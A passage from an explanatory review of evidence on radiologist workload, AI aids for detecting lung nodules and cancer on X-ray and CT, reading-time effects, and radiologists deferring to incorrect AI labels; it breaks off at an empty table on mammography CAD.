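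The reports with errors were not the quick ones, which suggests that haste was not the usual cause. But the X-ray times varied so much, with a standard deviation of 2.3 minutes for the reports with errors, that a sample of 30 could easily miss an effect. Interruptions such as phone calls also add to the recorded time, so a hasty reading can have a long recorded time. And a tired radiologist may read at the usual speed but notice less.

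In their review of this research, discussed in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin rightly complain that many of the studies rely on a few radiologists and a limited number of images. It seems safe to say that radiologists miss more on complex CT scans when they are made to read twice as fast, but the size of the effect on an ordinary busy day of chest X-rays is unknown.

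### A nodule at the edge of the scan

One well-documented case, which did not involve AI, shows how hard it is to blame a particular miss on workload, even when everybody agrees the workload was excessive. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates patients' complaints, published findings on it in November 2022.

On 4 November 2016, doctors at Hawke's Bay could not complete a colonoscopy on a woman in her sixties who had a strong family history of bowel cancer. She had a CT scan of the colon that afternoon instead, which the radiologist fitted in between booked patients. His report described only the colon. The scan also covered the bottom of the lungs and showed a 14 by 12 mm nodule in the right one.

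She had chest X-rays the next day and again in July 2017. The nodule was hidden behind the diaphragm, and even reviewers who knew where it was could not convincingly see it on either image. In January 2018 the same radiologist reported an abdominal X-ray on which the nodule was faintly visible, but did not mention it. A CT scan on 28 February 2020 found a mass of 44 by 39 mm. By then the cancer had probably spread to her other lung, and doctors later treated her for metastatic disease.

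The radiologist told the investigation that understaffing was at its worst in 2016 and 2017. Reading times got shorter, and a second look at a scan, by him or a colleague, became "virtually unattainable". The workstation for colon scans was in a small room off the main CT room, where distractions could break his concentration. He recalled that by early 2018 he was reporting 60 to 75 plain X-rays and 40 ultrasound scans a day.

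Much of this is his own testimony, but the health board accepted that the department had been under serious pressure. An external review at the time found that the service could knowingly overload its radiologists, let waiting lists grow, or do some of both, and warned that each option put quality and safety at risk.

Deputy Commissioner Vanessa Caldwell held both the radiologist and the health board responsible. She found that the radiologist had not provided services with reasonable care and skill, because the nodule on the 2016 scan was plain enough that he should have reported it. She found that the board had also breached patients' right to that standard of care, because it had not done enough as the workload rose. The board had approved money for outsourcing and recruitment in 2017, but by then the shortage was already putting patients at risk.

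The independent adviser, radiologist Helen Moore, did not fault the radiologist for the 2018 abdominal X-ray. She had shown it to colleagues, and a couple of them saw nothing until they had looked at the CT scan. Four radiologists reviewed the 2016 scan blind for the state accident insurer, and all four reported the mass, as did six of Moore's colleagues. This is better evidence than the usual review by someone who already knows the answer, but a radiologist asked about a single scan may suspect that there is something to find, and has no queue waiting.

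Moore thought that understaffing had almost certainly made the miss more likely, but that this was "impossible to prove". The hospital's review attributed the miss to fatigue, distraction and overload, but the reviewers had not spoken to the radiologist, who had left and did not learn of his mistake until about 2021. He could not remember whether he had overlooked the nodule or had seen it and forgotten to report it. An interruption could explain the second.

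Another possible explanation has little to do with workload. He was looking for tumours in the colon, and readers overlook things outside the area they are concentrating on even when they have time. The hospital later checked 200 abdominal CT scans from 2020, by which time it had begun to recruit and outsource, and found two with unreported lung nodules that needed further assessment. Better staffing had not eliminated this kind of error, but without a similar audit from 2016, nobody can tell whether it had become rarer.

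The patient's husband did not accept workload as an excuse. He thought the radiologist should have finished each task thoroughly before starting the next. Moore answered a similar point in her advice, writing that people in a department that is always short of staff get used to the pace and to being tired, and most of them cannot judge at the time whether they are still working safely.

A second New Zealand case concerns chest X-rays. In June 2017 a radiologist in Taranaki noticed a lesion in a woman's right lung but took it for the shadow of a nipple. In September 2019 another radiologist compared a new X-ray with the old one, apparently without reading the old report, and missed the lesion although it had grown. By the time the woman learned she had lung cancer, in late 2021, it was at stage 3 and surgery was no longer an option. Radiology Business' *Radiologists overlook lung lesion on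 X-ray* reports that Caldwell held workplace pressures and an inadequate working environment "largely responsible". The Health and Disability Commissioner's *Radiologists fail to detect a lesion on patients X-ray* states that one radiologist and the local health service were in breach.

The 2019 error looks like one that haste could cause, since reading the earlier report takes time. Haste is a less clear explanation for the 2017 error, because the radiologist found the lesion but misidentified it, which also happens when people are not in a hurry.

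### Do hurried readers rely more on AI?

If pressure causes misses, an AI aid should be most useful to the radiologists under the most pressure, and many of them expect this. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed staff at the five hospital sites of the LungIMPACT trial. One consultant valued the software as a second reader that could flag what a radiologist misses when a phone call interrupts a case. But an interrupted radiologist also has less time to check whether the software is right.

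Radiology has few, if any, experiments that vary time pressure while readers use an AI aid. Most reader studies do not put readers under clinical time pressure. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a test of a system that drafts CT reports, radiologists working without AI spent an average of 26 minutes on a scan and its report. They said the AI had not found anything they had missed, and attributed this to their own careful first review. The paper does not show whether they would say the same under a normal day's workload.

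The closest experiment comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this once without AI and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real model that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

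The team counted an answer as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. A harmful switch is a case of harmful deference, identified by comparing an expert's two answers.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
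| Average error in harmful switches (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent. They made up about 7% of answers in both conditions. That percentage understates the risk because it includes answers where a harmful switch was impossible, either because the AI was right or because the expert was already wrong. The errors in harmful switches were larger under the countdown, but with only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread, the difference could easily be due to chance.

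The increase in reliance is statistically significant (p = 0.017). Reliance is the distance an expert moved from their first estimate, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the AI's estimate. An expert who estimated 20% alone, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and then answered 30% would score 0.5. At the average scores in the table, the same expert would move 9.6 percentage points without a time limit and 10.8 with one. The difference is small, but it could change the decision in a case close to the 25% threshold.

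The measure also does not account for the direction in which an answer changes. A pathologist who ignored the AI and answered 10% the second time would still score 0.25. People in a hurry probably give less consistent answers, and inconsistency alone can raise the score. Relying more on the AI is not necessarily a mistake either. The experts were less accurate under the countdown when they worked alone, so it made sense to give the AI a little more weight. It would be automation bias only if they gave its bad advice more weight than their reduced accuracy justified.

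Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases, not from a clock on the screen. They cite mixed findings from other kinds of work. When time was short, people depended more on automation in one study and less in another.

Some of the disagreement may come from whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which is about AI advice in emergency medicine, discusses two earlier experiments on time pressure. The pressure seems to have made people less likely to depart from the AI's advice if they saw it from the start, and less likely to change their own decision if they had already made one.

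If radiologists behave the same way, the effect of a heavy workload depends on how the hospital has set up the software. In concurrent reading, where the marks are on the screen from the beginning, pressure would make radiologists wrongly defer to the software more often. In second reading, it would make them dismiss correct warnings more often, because a radiologist in a hurry would stick with the first impression. The pathology experiment, which showed the AI's estimate throughout the second round, gives little support to the first prediction. Participants relied on the AI more under the countdown, but they did not make harmful switches more often. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction with chest X-rays.

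Disagreeing with the software can also take longer than agreeing with it. One radiologist told the Royal College that an AI tool for stroke scans slowed work down, because it was often wrong and the radiologist then had to explain why in the report.

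## Do radiologists find more lung cancer, or read faster, with AI?

American radiologists used AI aids for mammography long before anybody had good evidence that they helped. The US regulator approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, and public health insurance was paying for it by 2002. By 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms.

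Early experiments had made CAD look useful. In one from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read old mammograms from 31 women who had developed breast cancer after a negative screening result and from 89 who had not. With CAD, they identified cancer in 42% of readings for the first group, up from 32%. The software marked something on 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases, and the radiologists recalled women in 24% of readings for that group, up from 17% without CAD. That is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, in an experiment where a quarter of the women had cancer. In a screening programme where 5 women in 1,000 have it, the same changes would cause about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

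In routine use, there was little evidence that CAD helped radiologists find more cancers. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied American mammography centres between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. A 2011 study found more recalls, no gain in sensitivity, and no sign that the cancers were smaller or at an earlier stage. Lehman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2015.

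The software has improved a great deal since then because current products use deep learning models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Humans for Detecting Lung Tumors on Radiographs?* reports that these models are more sensitive to nodules on chest X-rays. But sensitivity still varies widely between products. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* describes a test of seven commercial products on the chest X-rays of GPs' patients. Their sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% (Hall, 2026). About 72 of the 5,235 patients had a visible tumour, so the worst product found roughly 15 of them and the best found 56.

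VTM's *Umělá inteligence zvyšuje úspěšnost diagnostiky rakoviny plic z rentgenových snímků* reports on a Korean experiment in which 20 radiologists and 10 students read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from men with lung cancer. They then reread the images with one of two AI aids, without knowing that one was much less accurate than the other. Sensitivity rose from 53% to 63% and specificity from 88% to 94% with the better aid, but the readers did not improve with the worse one.

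### A randomised trial of chest X-rays

The best evidence that an AI aid helps with chest X-rays comes from a South Korean health-screening centre. Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, randomly assigned 10,476 people to have their X-ray read with or without commercial AI software by one of three experienced radiologists. The team counted "actionable" nodules that a CT scan confirmed within three months. These were solid nodules larger than 8 mm or partly solid ones with a solid part larger than 6 mm.

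| | With AI (5,238 people) | Without AI (5,238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reports | 122 | 100 |
| False referrals | 56 | 56 |
| Actionable nodules found | 31 | 13 |
| Malignant nodules found | 8 | 0 |

The radiologists with AI found more than twice as many actionable nodules, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.008). They wrote 22 more positive reports without causing any more false referrals, which never happened with CAD in mammography. The absolute gain is small, about one extra actionable nodule per 290 X-rays, because few people at a check-up have such a nodule. The radiologist William Auffermann put that share at 1.1% in an editorial described in AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*. If the two groups had equal numbers of nodules, the radiologists found a little over half of them with AI and fewer than a quarter without.

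Auffermann valued the trial mainly because it took place in ordinary practice. In some experiments nearly half the images are abnormal, and readers who expect that much disease may read differently. According to AJMC's *Randomized Prospective Trial Suggests AI Improves Lung Cancer Screening*, his reservations were that the trial had one site and few radiologists and left the effect on reading time unclear. The radiologists also knew which X-rays came with AI output, so they may have looked harder for nodules on those.

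Actionable nodules are usually not cancer. Of the 31 that radiologists found with AI, at most 8 were malignant. RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-Rays* (2023) shows the X-ray of a 73-year-old man in the group without AI, whose radiologist overlooked a faint spot in the upper left lung. CT revealed a 9 mm solid nodule. It later shrank, and his doctors concluded it was inflammation. He counts as a miss in the trial's figures, although finding the nodule would have brought him only worry and more scans.

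The eight cancers are therefore the more important result, though they are less certain. The difference between eight and none is statistically significant, but a few more or fewer cases in either group would change the estimate a lot. Only 11% of the participants had ever smoked, so the benefit might be larger among patients whom GPs send for an X-ray because of symptoms. It might also be smaller, because those patients have more scars, infections and other shadows for the software to mark. The results do not show whether the eight patients lived longer because radiologists found their cancers on that X-ray.

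### Early cancers on CT

A reader study can include far more cancers than a trial of healthy people would produce. In *Deep Learning Model with Nodule Indexing Tailored to Early-Stage Lung Cancer Detection* (2026), Schroeder, Cormier and colleagues had 16 American radiologists read 340 chest CT scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least a month apart. The set contained 133 scans with lung cancer, 61 with benign nodules and 146 normal ones. The team deliberately made the set difficult. Of its 91 small cancers, 64 came from early rounds of the American screening trial, whose radiologists had missed some of them.

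| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.585 | 0.727 |
| Specificity | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| Time per scan | 133 seconds | 116 seconds |

With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by 14 percentage points and their specificity hardly changed, so they were not simply calling more scans abnormal. On the study's main measure, a detection counted only if the radiologist marked the cancer in the right place. Yee reports in *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* that the gains were largest for cancers under 10 mm, which matter most for early diagnosis.

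The software alone produced 1.37 false marks per scan. Since specificity stayed above 91%, the radiologists must have rejected most of those marks. They seem to have rejected some correct ones too, because the software alone had a sensitivity of 0.804, compared with 0.727 for radiologists using it, although the two figures may not be based on exactly the same definition of a hit.

Radiologists in a hospital would probably gain less than this. The test set was full of cancers that other people had missed, which gave the AI unusually many chances to help. More than a third of the scans showed cancer, and a radiologist who knows that will take a faint mark more seriously than one who has read 50 normal scans that day. If the same percentages applied to 1,000 screening scans, 10 of them with cancer, radiologists using AI would find one or two more cancers and raise about five more false alarms,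 and even half that gain would be worthwhile.

*AI-based improvement in lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, an experiment with X-rays from the same American screening trial, suggests that the benefit also depends on the radiologist's experience. Trainee radiologists recommended a CT scan for 70% of visible cancers with AI and 55% without it. Qualified radiologists found no more cancers with AI, but they sent 11.7% of healthy people for CT instead of 16.4%, because the software helped them dismiss harmless shadows.

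### Cancers on old images

Much of the evidence for AI aids comes from existing images. *A Systematic Review* (2025) covers 34 studies of AI for lung nodules on chest X-rays, at least 31 of which were retrospective. In a typical study, researchers collect X-rays on which readers missed a cancer, run the software on them, and count how many it flags.

University Hospitals Cleveland ran Qure.ai's software on X-rays from a teaching collection. The original reports mentioned no nodule, but all the patients later proved to have lung cancer. The software flagged 26.7% of the cancers, including 2 of 5 early-stage ones, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). The published percentages would fit a sample of only 15 cancers, of which the software flagged four. Qure.ai's chief medical officer said that using AI this way "will substantially reduce missed diagnoses", although the software missed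 almost three-quarters of the cancers and the announcement gives no figure for false alarms.

A flag on an old image also doesn't show that the patient would have had an earlier diagnosis. The radiologist would have had to notice the mark, believe it and recommend a CT scan, and the patient would have had to get one. Healio's *Artificial intelligence improves detection during chest X-ray interpretation* (2024) reports an experiment in which doctors who were not radiologists detected more lung lesions with AI, but their decisions about patients did not change.

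Mammography researchers have the same problem on a larger scale. Radiologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed studies of cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Depending on the study, AI detected 5% to 78% of the cancers that had left visible signs on the previous mammogram. One of the reviewers, Hannah Milch, said in Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026) that only prospective studies can show whether using AI changes patients' outcomes.

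Running the software on every image, instead of only on known misses, gives a better idea of the work involved. Topff and colleagues used an AI system to check 25,104 chest X-rays at two institutions after radiologists had signed the reports. They found clinically relevant misses on 0.1% of the X-rays, or about 25, including collapsed lungs and patches of infection as well as nodules, but they also had to sort through many other disagreements between the AI and the reports. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* describes a similar check of CT scans at one NHS trust. Researchers confirmed missed nodules on 0.32% of scans, but only 9.2% of the software's nodule alerts were real misses, so someone had to review about 11 alerts to find one overlooked nodule, most likely a benign one.

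In the largest project of this kind, AI software analysed 494,688 chest X-rays at 41 hospitals in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania between January 2025 and August 2026, and radiologists checked the ones it flagged. They sent 4,288 patients for further tests. When the team presented its results, these tests had confirmed 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, or about one for every 20 patients tested, which is a good yield. Another 245 suspicious findings were still under investigation. McNulty (2026) reports in *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis* that in a smaller pilot at six European hospitals, doctors found early lung cancer in 1.6% of the patients the software had flagged.

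Nobody knows how many of the 209 cancers the hospitals would have found anyway. Origo's *Rejtett tüdődaganatokat talált a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) points out that the project had no control group and did not show that AI finds cancers at an earlier stage. Where the stage was known, 44% of the cancers had not spread to distant organs, but that figure could reflect the software, the patients or the hospitals' usual practice. The patients' ages are one reason to think that some of the cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. Of the 189 patients whose age was on record, 45.5% were outside the target group for CT screening because they were under 55 or at least 75.

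### No gain in Munich

In 2026, Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a study that tested AI on a hospital's ordinary mix of patients, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the chest X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients once without AI and once with each of four commercial products, with two weeks between readings. They looked for nodules and four other abnormalities, including fluid around the lungs and collapsed lungs.

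None of the products consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For nodules and for fluid, several pairings of radiologist and product were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because they produced more false positives. Four of the five radiologists still felt more confident with AI. Some consulted a senior colleague less often, which saves time but removes a check on misplaced confidence.

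The pairings in which radiologists did worse with AI are weaker evidence of harm than they look. Five radiologists, four products and five abnormalities make 100 comparisons. Even if AI had no effect, about five of these would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, unless the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The same caution applies to the few pairings in which AI reduced consultations or CT requests.

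The team's method of checking readings may also have hidden a benefit. They treated the hospital's final report as correct, supplemented by CT results where they existed. If the software helped a radiologist find a small tumour that the original report had missed, and the patient had no CT scan, the team would have counted the finding as a false positive. The Korean trial of health-check participants used CT to confirm nodules, so such findings could be counted as correct.

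A benefit as large as the one in Korea would have been very hard to detect in Munich. The radiologists in Korea found 3.4 more actionable nodules per 1,000 people with AI, which would be about four patients in a group of 1,200. Hospital patients probably have more nodules than healthy people at a check-up, but a few extra finds would hardly affect a measure of accuracy that covers five abnormalities. The two results are therefore compatible, because AI may help radiologists catch a rare nodule without making a measurable difference to most of their work.

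The Munich result counts against the claim that a hospital can buy any leading product and expect its radiologists to become more accurate. These radiologists were fairly junior, and the experiment with trainees suggests that such readers have the most to gain. They had four chances to improve but did not do so consistently with any of the products.

### More nodules, but no cancers

With AI, radiologists can report many more nodules on CT, with no evidence that they find more cancer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals* (2026), randomised 911 people who had chosen to have a low-dose CT scan as part of a health check in Seoul. Ten chest radiologists read the scans and reported nodules of 4 mm or more. In the AI group, commercial software had already detected, classified and measured the nodules,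 and its results were on the screen.

| | With AI (447 people) | Without AI (464 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any nodule reported | 52.9% | 32.6% |
| Higher-risk nodule reported | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| Follow-up CT recommended | 15.3% | 7.4% |
| Lung cancer diagnosed | 0 | 0 |
| Reading time | 187 seconds | 172 seconds |

Higher-risk nodules are those in category 3 or 4 of Lung-RADS, an American scale. These categories call for an earlier repeat scan or further tests. All the differences are statistically significant except the one in reading time (p = 0.23).

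For every 100 people scanned, radiologists with AI reported nodules in 20 more people than radiologists without it, and sent 8 more for another scan. Because the trial was randomised, differences between the people in the two groups are unlikely to explain this. Without AI, radiologists must have been overlooking many nodules or deciding not to mention them. The detection rate in this trial is the share of scans on which the radiologist reported a nodule, so it may include some marks that were not nodules. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026), two commercial products produced 5 to 8 false positives per scan on routine CT, while two radiologists working alone produced 1.6 to 3.6.

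Most small nodules are scars or other leftovers of old infections. Reporting one helps the patient only if it is an early cancer or the radiologist can't rule that out. Other patients get a repeat scan, some extra radiation and months of uncertainty. The Korean X-ray trial generally counted only nodules larger than 8 mm, whereas 4 mm was enough here, so it isn't surprising that AI added so many more nodules on CT.

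Although no cancers were found, some of the extra nodules could still be malignant. Doctors had followed the participants for a median of only about seven months, and a slow-growing tumour might not attract attention until a later scan. The trial was also far too small to compare cancer rates. In the X-ray trial, radiologists using AI found 8 cancers among 5,238 people, a rate that predicts less than one in a group of 447. CT finds more cancers than X-ray, but even if the true rate were 0.7%, the AI group could have had none by chance.

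The trial shows the burden of the extra findings but doesn't settle whether they benefit patients. The balance would be better among heavy smokers, because more of their nodules are cancers. In comments reported by AuntMinnie, Hwang's team asked how much follow-up a health service should pay for in people who are unlikely to have lung cancer.

### Reading time

The trial also found no time saving from AI. Its radiologists took 15 seconds longer per scan with AI, though the difference could be due to chance, while those in the CT reader study saved 17 seconds. Results for chest X-rays also conflict. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) measured how long 11 radiologists at a Korean general hospital took to read 18,680 X-rays. The hospital showed them the AI output for two months and hid it for another two. In *Concordance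 rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, Kim and colleagues compared reading times at Korean health-screening centres before and after the centres introduced a product from the same company.

| | Image | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, all images | Chest X-ray | 14.8 s | 13.3 s |
| AI found no abnormality | Chest X-ray | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
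| AI found an abnormality | Chest X-ray | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |
| Kim and colleagues | Chest X-ray | 14 s | 19 s |
| Schroeder and colleagues | CT | 133 s | 116 s |
| Hwang and colleagues | Low-dose CT | 172 s | 187 s |

In Munich, three of the five radiologists read chest X-rays faster with AI, saving between 6 and 17 seconds per case, several times the average saving of 1.5 seconds in the Korean hospital. The Munich radiologists were less experienced, and they were reading in an experiment, without phone calls and without their answers going to patients. The Korean radiologists had at least ten years' experience and took only about 15 seconds per X-ray without AI, so they had little time to save. Over two months and 9,109 X-rays, they saved less than four hours in total, or about 20 minutes per radiologist.

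Even that saving is uncertain. The radiologists could see the AI scores on their worklist and may have picked out the easy images. They did read a larger share of normal X-rays in the months with AI. The researchers also excluded every reading longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total. Some of these were probably interrupted, but in others the radiologist may have been puzzling over a doubtful mark.

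Software that writes part of the report can save more time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review from November 2026, includes a study in which radiologists who started from an AI draft of a chest X-ray report took 19.8 seconds instead of 34.2. That study's corresponding author worked for the company that developed the software.

AI can spare radiologists a long search or the work of measuring a nodule, but they must check every mark and describe every extra nodule in the report. In the low-dose CT trial, radiologists with AI described nodules on more than half of the scans instead of a third, so they did more work in roughly the same time. Hwang and colleagues also attributed the lack of time savings to the awkward connection between the software and the hospital's image archive, and suspected that radiologists take extra care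 when an AI result directly affects a patient's treatment. An earlier study in routine practice, covered by Imaging Technology News (2022), found that chest radiologists read CT scans 22% faster with AI support, saving about an hour a day.

Radiologists may also get faster with AI as they practise using it. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) followed two Beijing hospitals that introduced software for lung nodules. At Anzhen Hospital, junior radiologists needed 9.2 minutes to draft a chest CT report before the change, 8.5 minutes in the first year after it and 6.6 in the second. Their times for CT scans of other parts of the body stayed the same, which makes it less likely that they had become quicker at everything. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, drafting took slightly longer in the first year, but the difference was not significant,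 and the study has no second-year data from there.

When the researchers pooled the two hospitals, AI appeared to add 0.86 minutes per report. Much of that increase probably comes from a change in the mix of hospitals. Changgung, where a chest report took about 6 minutes, supplied 79% of the chest reports from before AI. Anzhen, where one took about 9 minutes even without AI, supplied 75% of those from afterwards, so the average time would have gone up even if the software had made no difference.

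Case mix might also explain why the two Korean studies of chest X-rays disagree. At the health-screening centres, AI slowed the reading of normal images and slightly sped up the reading of abnormal ones, the reverse of what happened at the general hospital. Shin and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the different patients and an older version of the software, which covered fewer abnormalities and did not score each one separately.

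In their own hospital, radiologists spent longer on images with a high AI score even when the score was hidden, presumably because those images were harder to read. The effect was stronger when they could see the score. Each additional 10 points on the score for a nodule was associated with 1.7 more seconds of reading time when the score was visible, and 1.0 when it was hidden. The radiologists evidently took the warnings seriously enough to check them.

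They made up for it on images that the software classified as normal, which they read in 10.8 seconds instead of 13.1. Shin and colleagues think that seeing the AI result match their own reading gave them the confidence to decide faster. Reading these images faster is sensible as long as the software is right, but they also include every cancer it missed.

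## What do radiologists do when the AI wrongly calls a cancer normal?

Hospitals rarely have both proven cancers that an AI aid called normal and a record of how the same radiologists would have reported them without the aid, so a team at Brown University simulated the situation.

### Four cancers labelled "normal"

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used 90 chest X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Half came from patients with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and half from people whose CT scan within two weeks of the X-ray showed no nodule. The AI was a sham, and Michael Atalay, a chest radiologist on the team, decided its output for each image. It called 4 of the cancers normal and 8 of the nodule-free patients abnormal, and was right about the other 78.

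Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years' experience read all 90 images in four sessions at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They believed they were testing several AI programs. The experimenter told them that each program scored above 0.85 for accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and this was also true of the sham.

In the first session the radiologists had no AI. In the other three, each image had the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner, and the experimenter read it out over a video call. These three sessions differed in how the AI result was presented. In one, the radiologists were told that the result would be kept on file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session the result was again kept, and a box marked the suspicious area on every image labelled "Abnormal". One radiologist saw through the cover story,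 so the team analysed the answers of the other five.

| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' misses on the 4 cancers the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.4–16.0% | 21.5–46.9% | 17.7–38.1% | 9.4–39.6% |
| Readers' false positives on the 8 healthy patients the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
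| 95% confidence interval | 19.4–82.3% | 67.5–94.8% | 59.0–92.2% | 52.7–93.8% |

Without the AI, the radiologists recommended a CT scan for nearly every patient whose cancer it would later call normal. When they saw the AI's wrong label, they failed to recommend a scan for between a fifth and a third of these patients. All three increases in missed scans are statistically significant. This is harmful deference in the strict sense, because the same radiologists had judged the same images correctly without the label.

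These percentages are based on only 20 readings per session, with five radiologists each reading four cancer images. They come from a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and images, so they don't match whole numbers of readings, but 2.7% is unlikely to represent more than one miss, and 33.0% represents about six or seven. Different results on one of the four images would have changed the percentages a lot.

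The session without AI also always came first, but a general change of habit over the 16 months of the experiment cannot explain the results, because the radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's label in every group of images. With AI, they found more of the cancers that it labelled correctly and made fewer mistakes on the healthy patients that it labelled correctly. They also sent for CT more of the eight healthy patients that it labelled wrongly. If they had just become more reluctant to recommend CT scans, they would have missed more of the correctly labelled cancers and sent fewer healthy patients for scans.

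The comparisons between the three AI sessions are much weaker evidence. Misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when the AI drew boxes (p = 0.04), but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen each image three times. The boxes also can't have pointed to the missed cancers, because images the AI labelled normal had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the images without boxes. That is possible, but the order of the sessions could also explain the drop.

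The comparison between keeping and deleting the AI's result is fairer, because the team varied the order of those two sessions. When the radiologists believed the result would be deleted, their false positives fell from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03), or about two readings out of 40. Their misses fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that could be due to chance. Both ideas might work as safeguards, but this experiment alone is weak evidence for either.

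Bernstein and colleagues argue that the true effect is probably larger in a hospital, for two reasons. First, their radiologists knew that no patient or lawyer would see their answers, so they had little to fear from a record of disagreeing with the AI. But a radiologist with a real patient may also look harder before accepting the AI's label. Second, the team picked cancers that radiologists were likely to recognise, and a wrong AI result should sway them more easily when a cancer is doubtful. But deference can cause a missed cancer only if the radiologist would otherwise have caught it, and real software tends to miss cancers that radiologists miss too.

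### A mark withdrawn

In the Korean experiment, 30 readers used either a good or a poor AI aid, and improved only with the good one. Both aids were real software that made its own mistakes. They were the same kind of model, but the researchers had trained the poor one on a tenth of the data. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) reports that the good aid found all of the cancers that the researchers had classed as easy, 93% of the intermediate ones and 46% of the difficult ones. The poor aid found 92%, 50% and 25%.

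Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, counted how often readers changed their original reading to follow the AI. Readers with the good aid did so in 67% of cases (224 of 334), and readers with the poor aid in 59% (229 of 386). Each group made 1,800 readings, so the 334 and 386 cases are presumably those in which the first reading and the AI disagreed.

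Readers followed the poor aid almost as often as the good one. With the poor aid, their accuracy stayed at 0.75 on the same scale from guessing to perfect, so the harmful changes to their readings must have roughly cancelled out the helpful ones. With the good aid, their accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.82.

One of the changes for the worse involved a 65-year-old man who had a chest X-ray as part of a health check. A chest radiologist with 17 years' experience first read it without AI and marked a mass in the upper right lung as cancer. In the second session, the poorly performing AI labelled the X-ray normal, and the radiologist removed the mark and called it normal too. A CT scan showed a 3 cm mass in the same place, which proved to be an invasive cancer.

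A single case is weak evidence, since radiologists also change their minds for no apparent reason. In a British mammography trial where 50 readers read every case both with and without CAD, a reader's two decisions on the same case differed about 28% of the time, although CAD had no significant effect on average. But this cancer was not too faint to see, because the radiologist had already seen it.

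The researchers also documented a case in which the aid corrected a radiologist's mistake. A radiologist with 16 years' experience had called a 71-year-old man's X-ray normal. The good aid marked an area overlapping the diaphragm with a score of 89%, and the radiologist accepted the suggestion. The man had a cancer 6.8 cm across. Ignoring the aid in both cases would have preserved the first man's diagnosis, but this man's cancer would have been missed.

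Experience did not seem to protect readers. Morton (2023) reports in *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* that expertise, familiarity with AI, attitudes towards it and a personality score for perseverance had no significant effect on accuracy with AI. Readers were more likely to reach the right answer if their first reading was right, the AI was right, or the image was easy.

### Missing marks on mammograms

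*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports the oldest of these experiments in mammography, which grew out of the British trial. Researchers at City University in London wanted to know how readers respond to cancers that CAD misses, but the trial contained only about 16 of them. So they assembled a new set of mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. CAD had failed on 20 of the 30 cancer cases, leaving 9 without any mark and marking only the wrong places on the other 11.

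Twenty readers who used CAD recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% in the trial. The researchers did not know whether CAD had misled the readers or the mammograms were unusually hard to read, so they had 19 other readers read the same set without CAD.

| Share of correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
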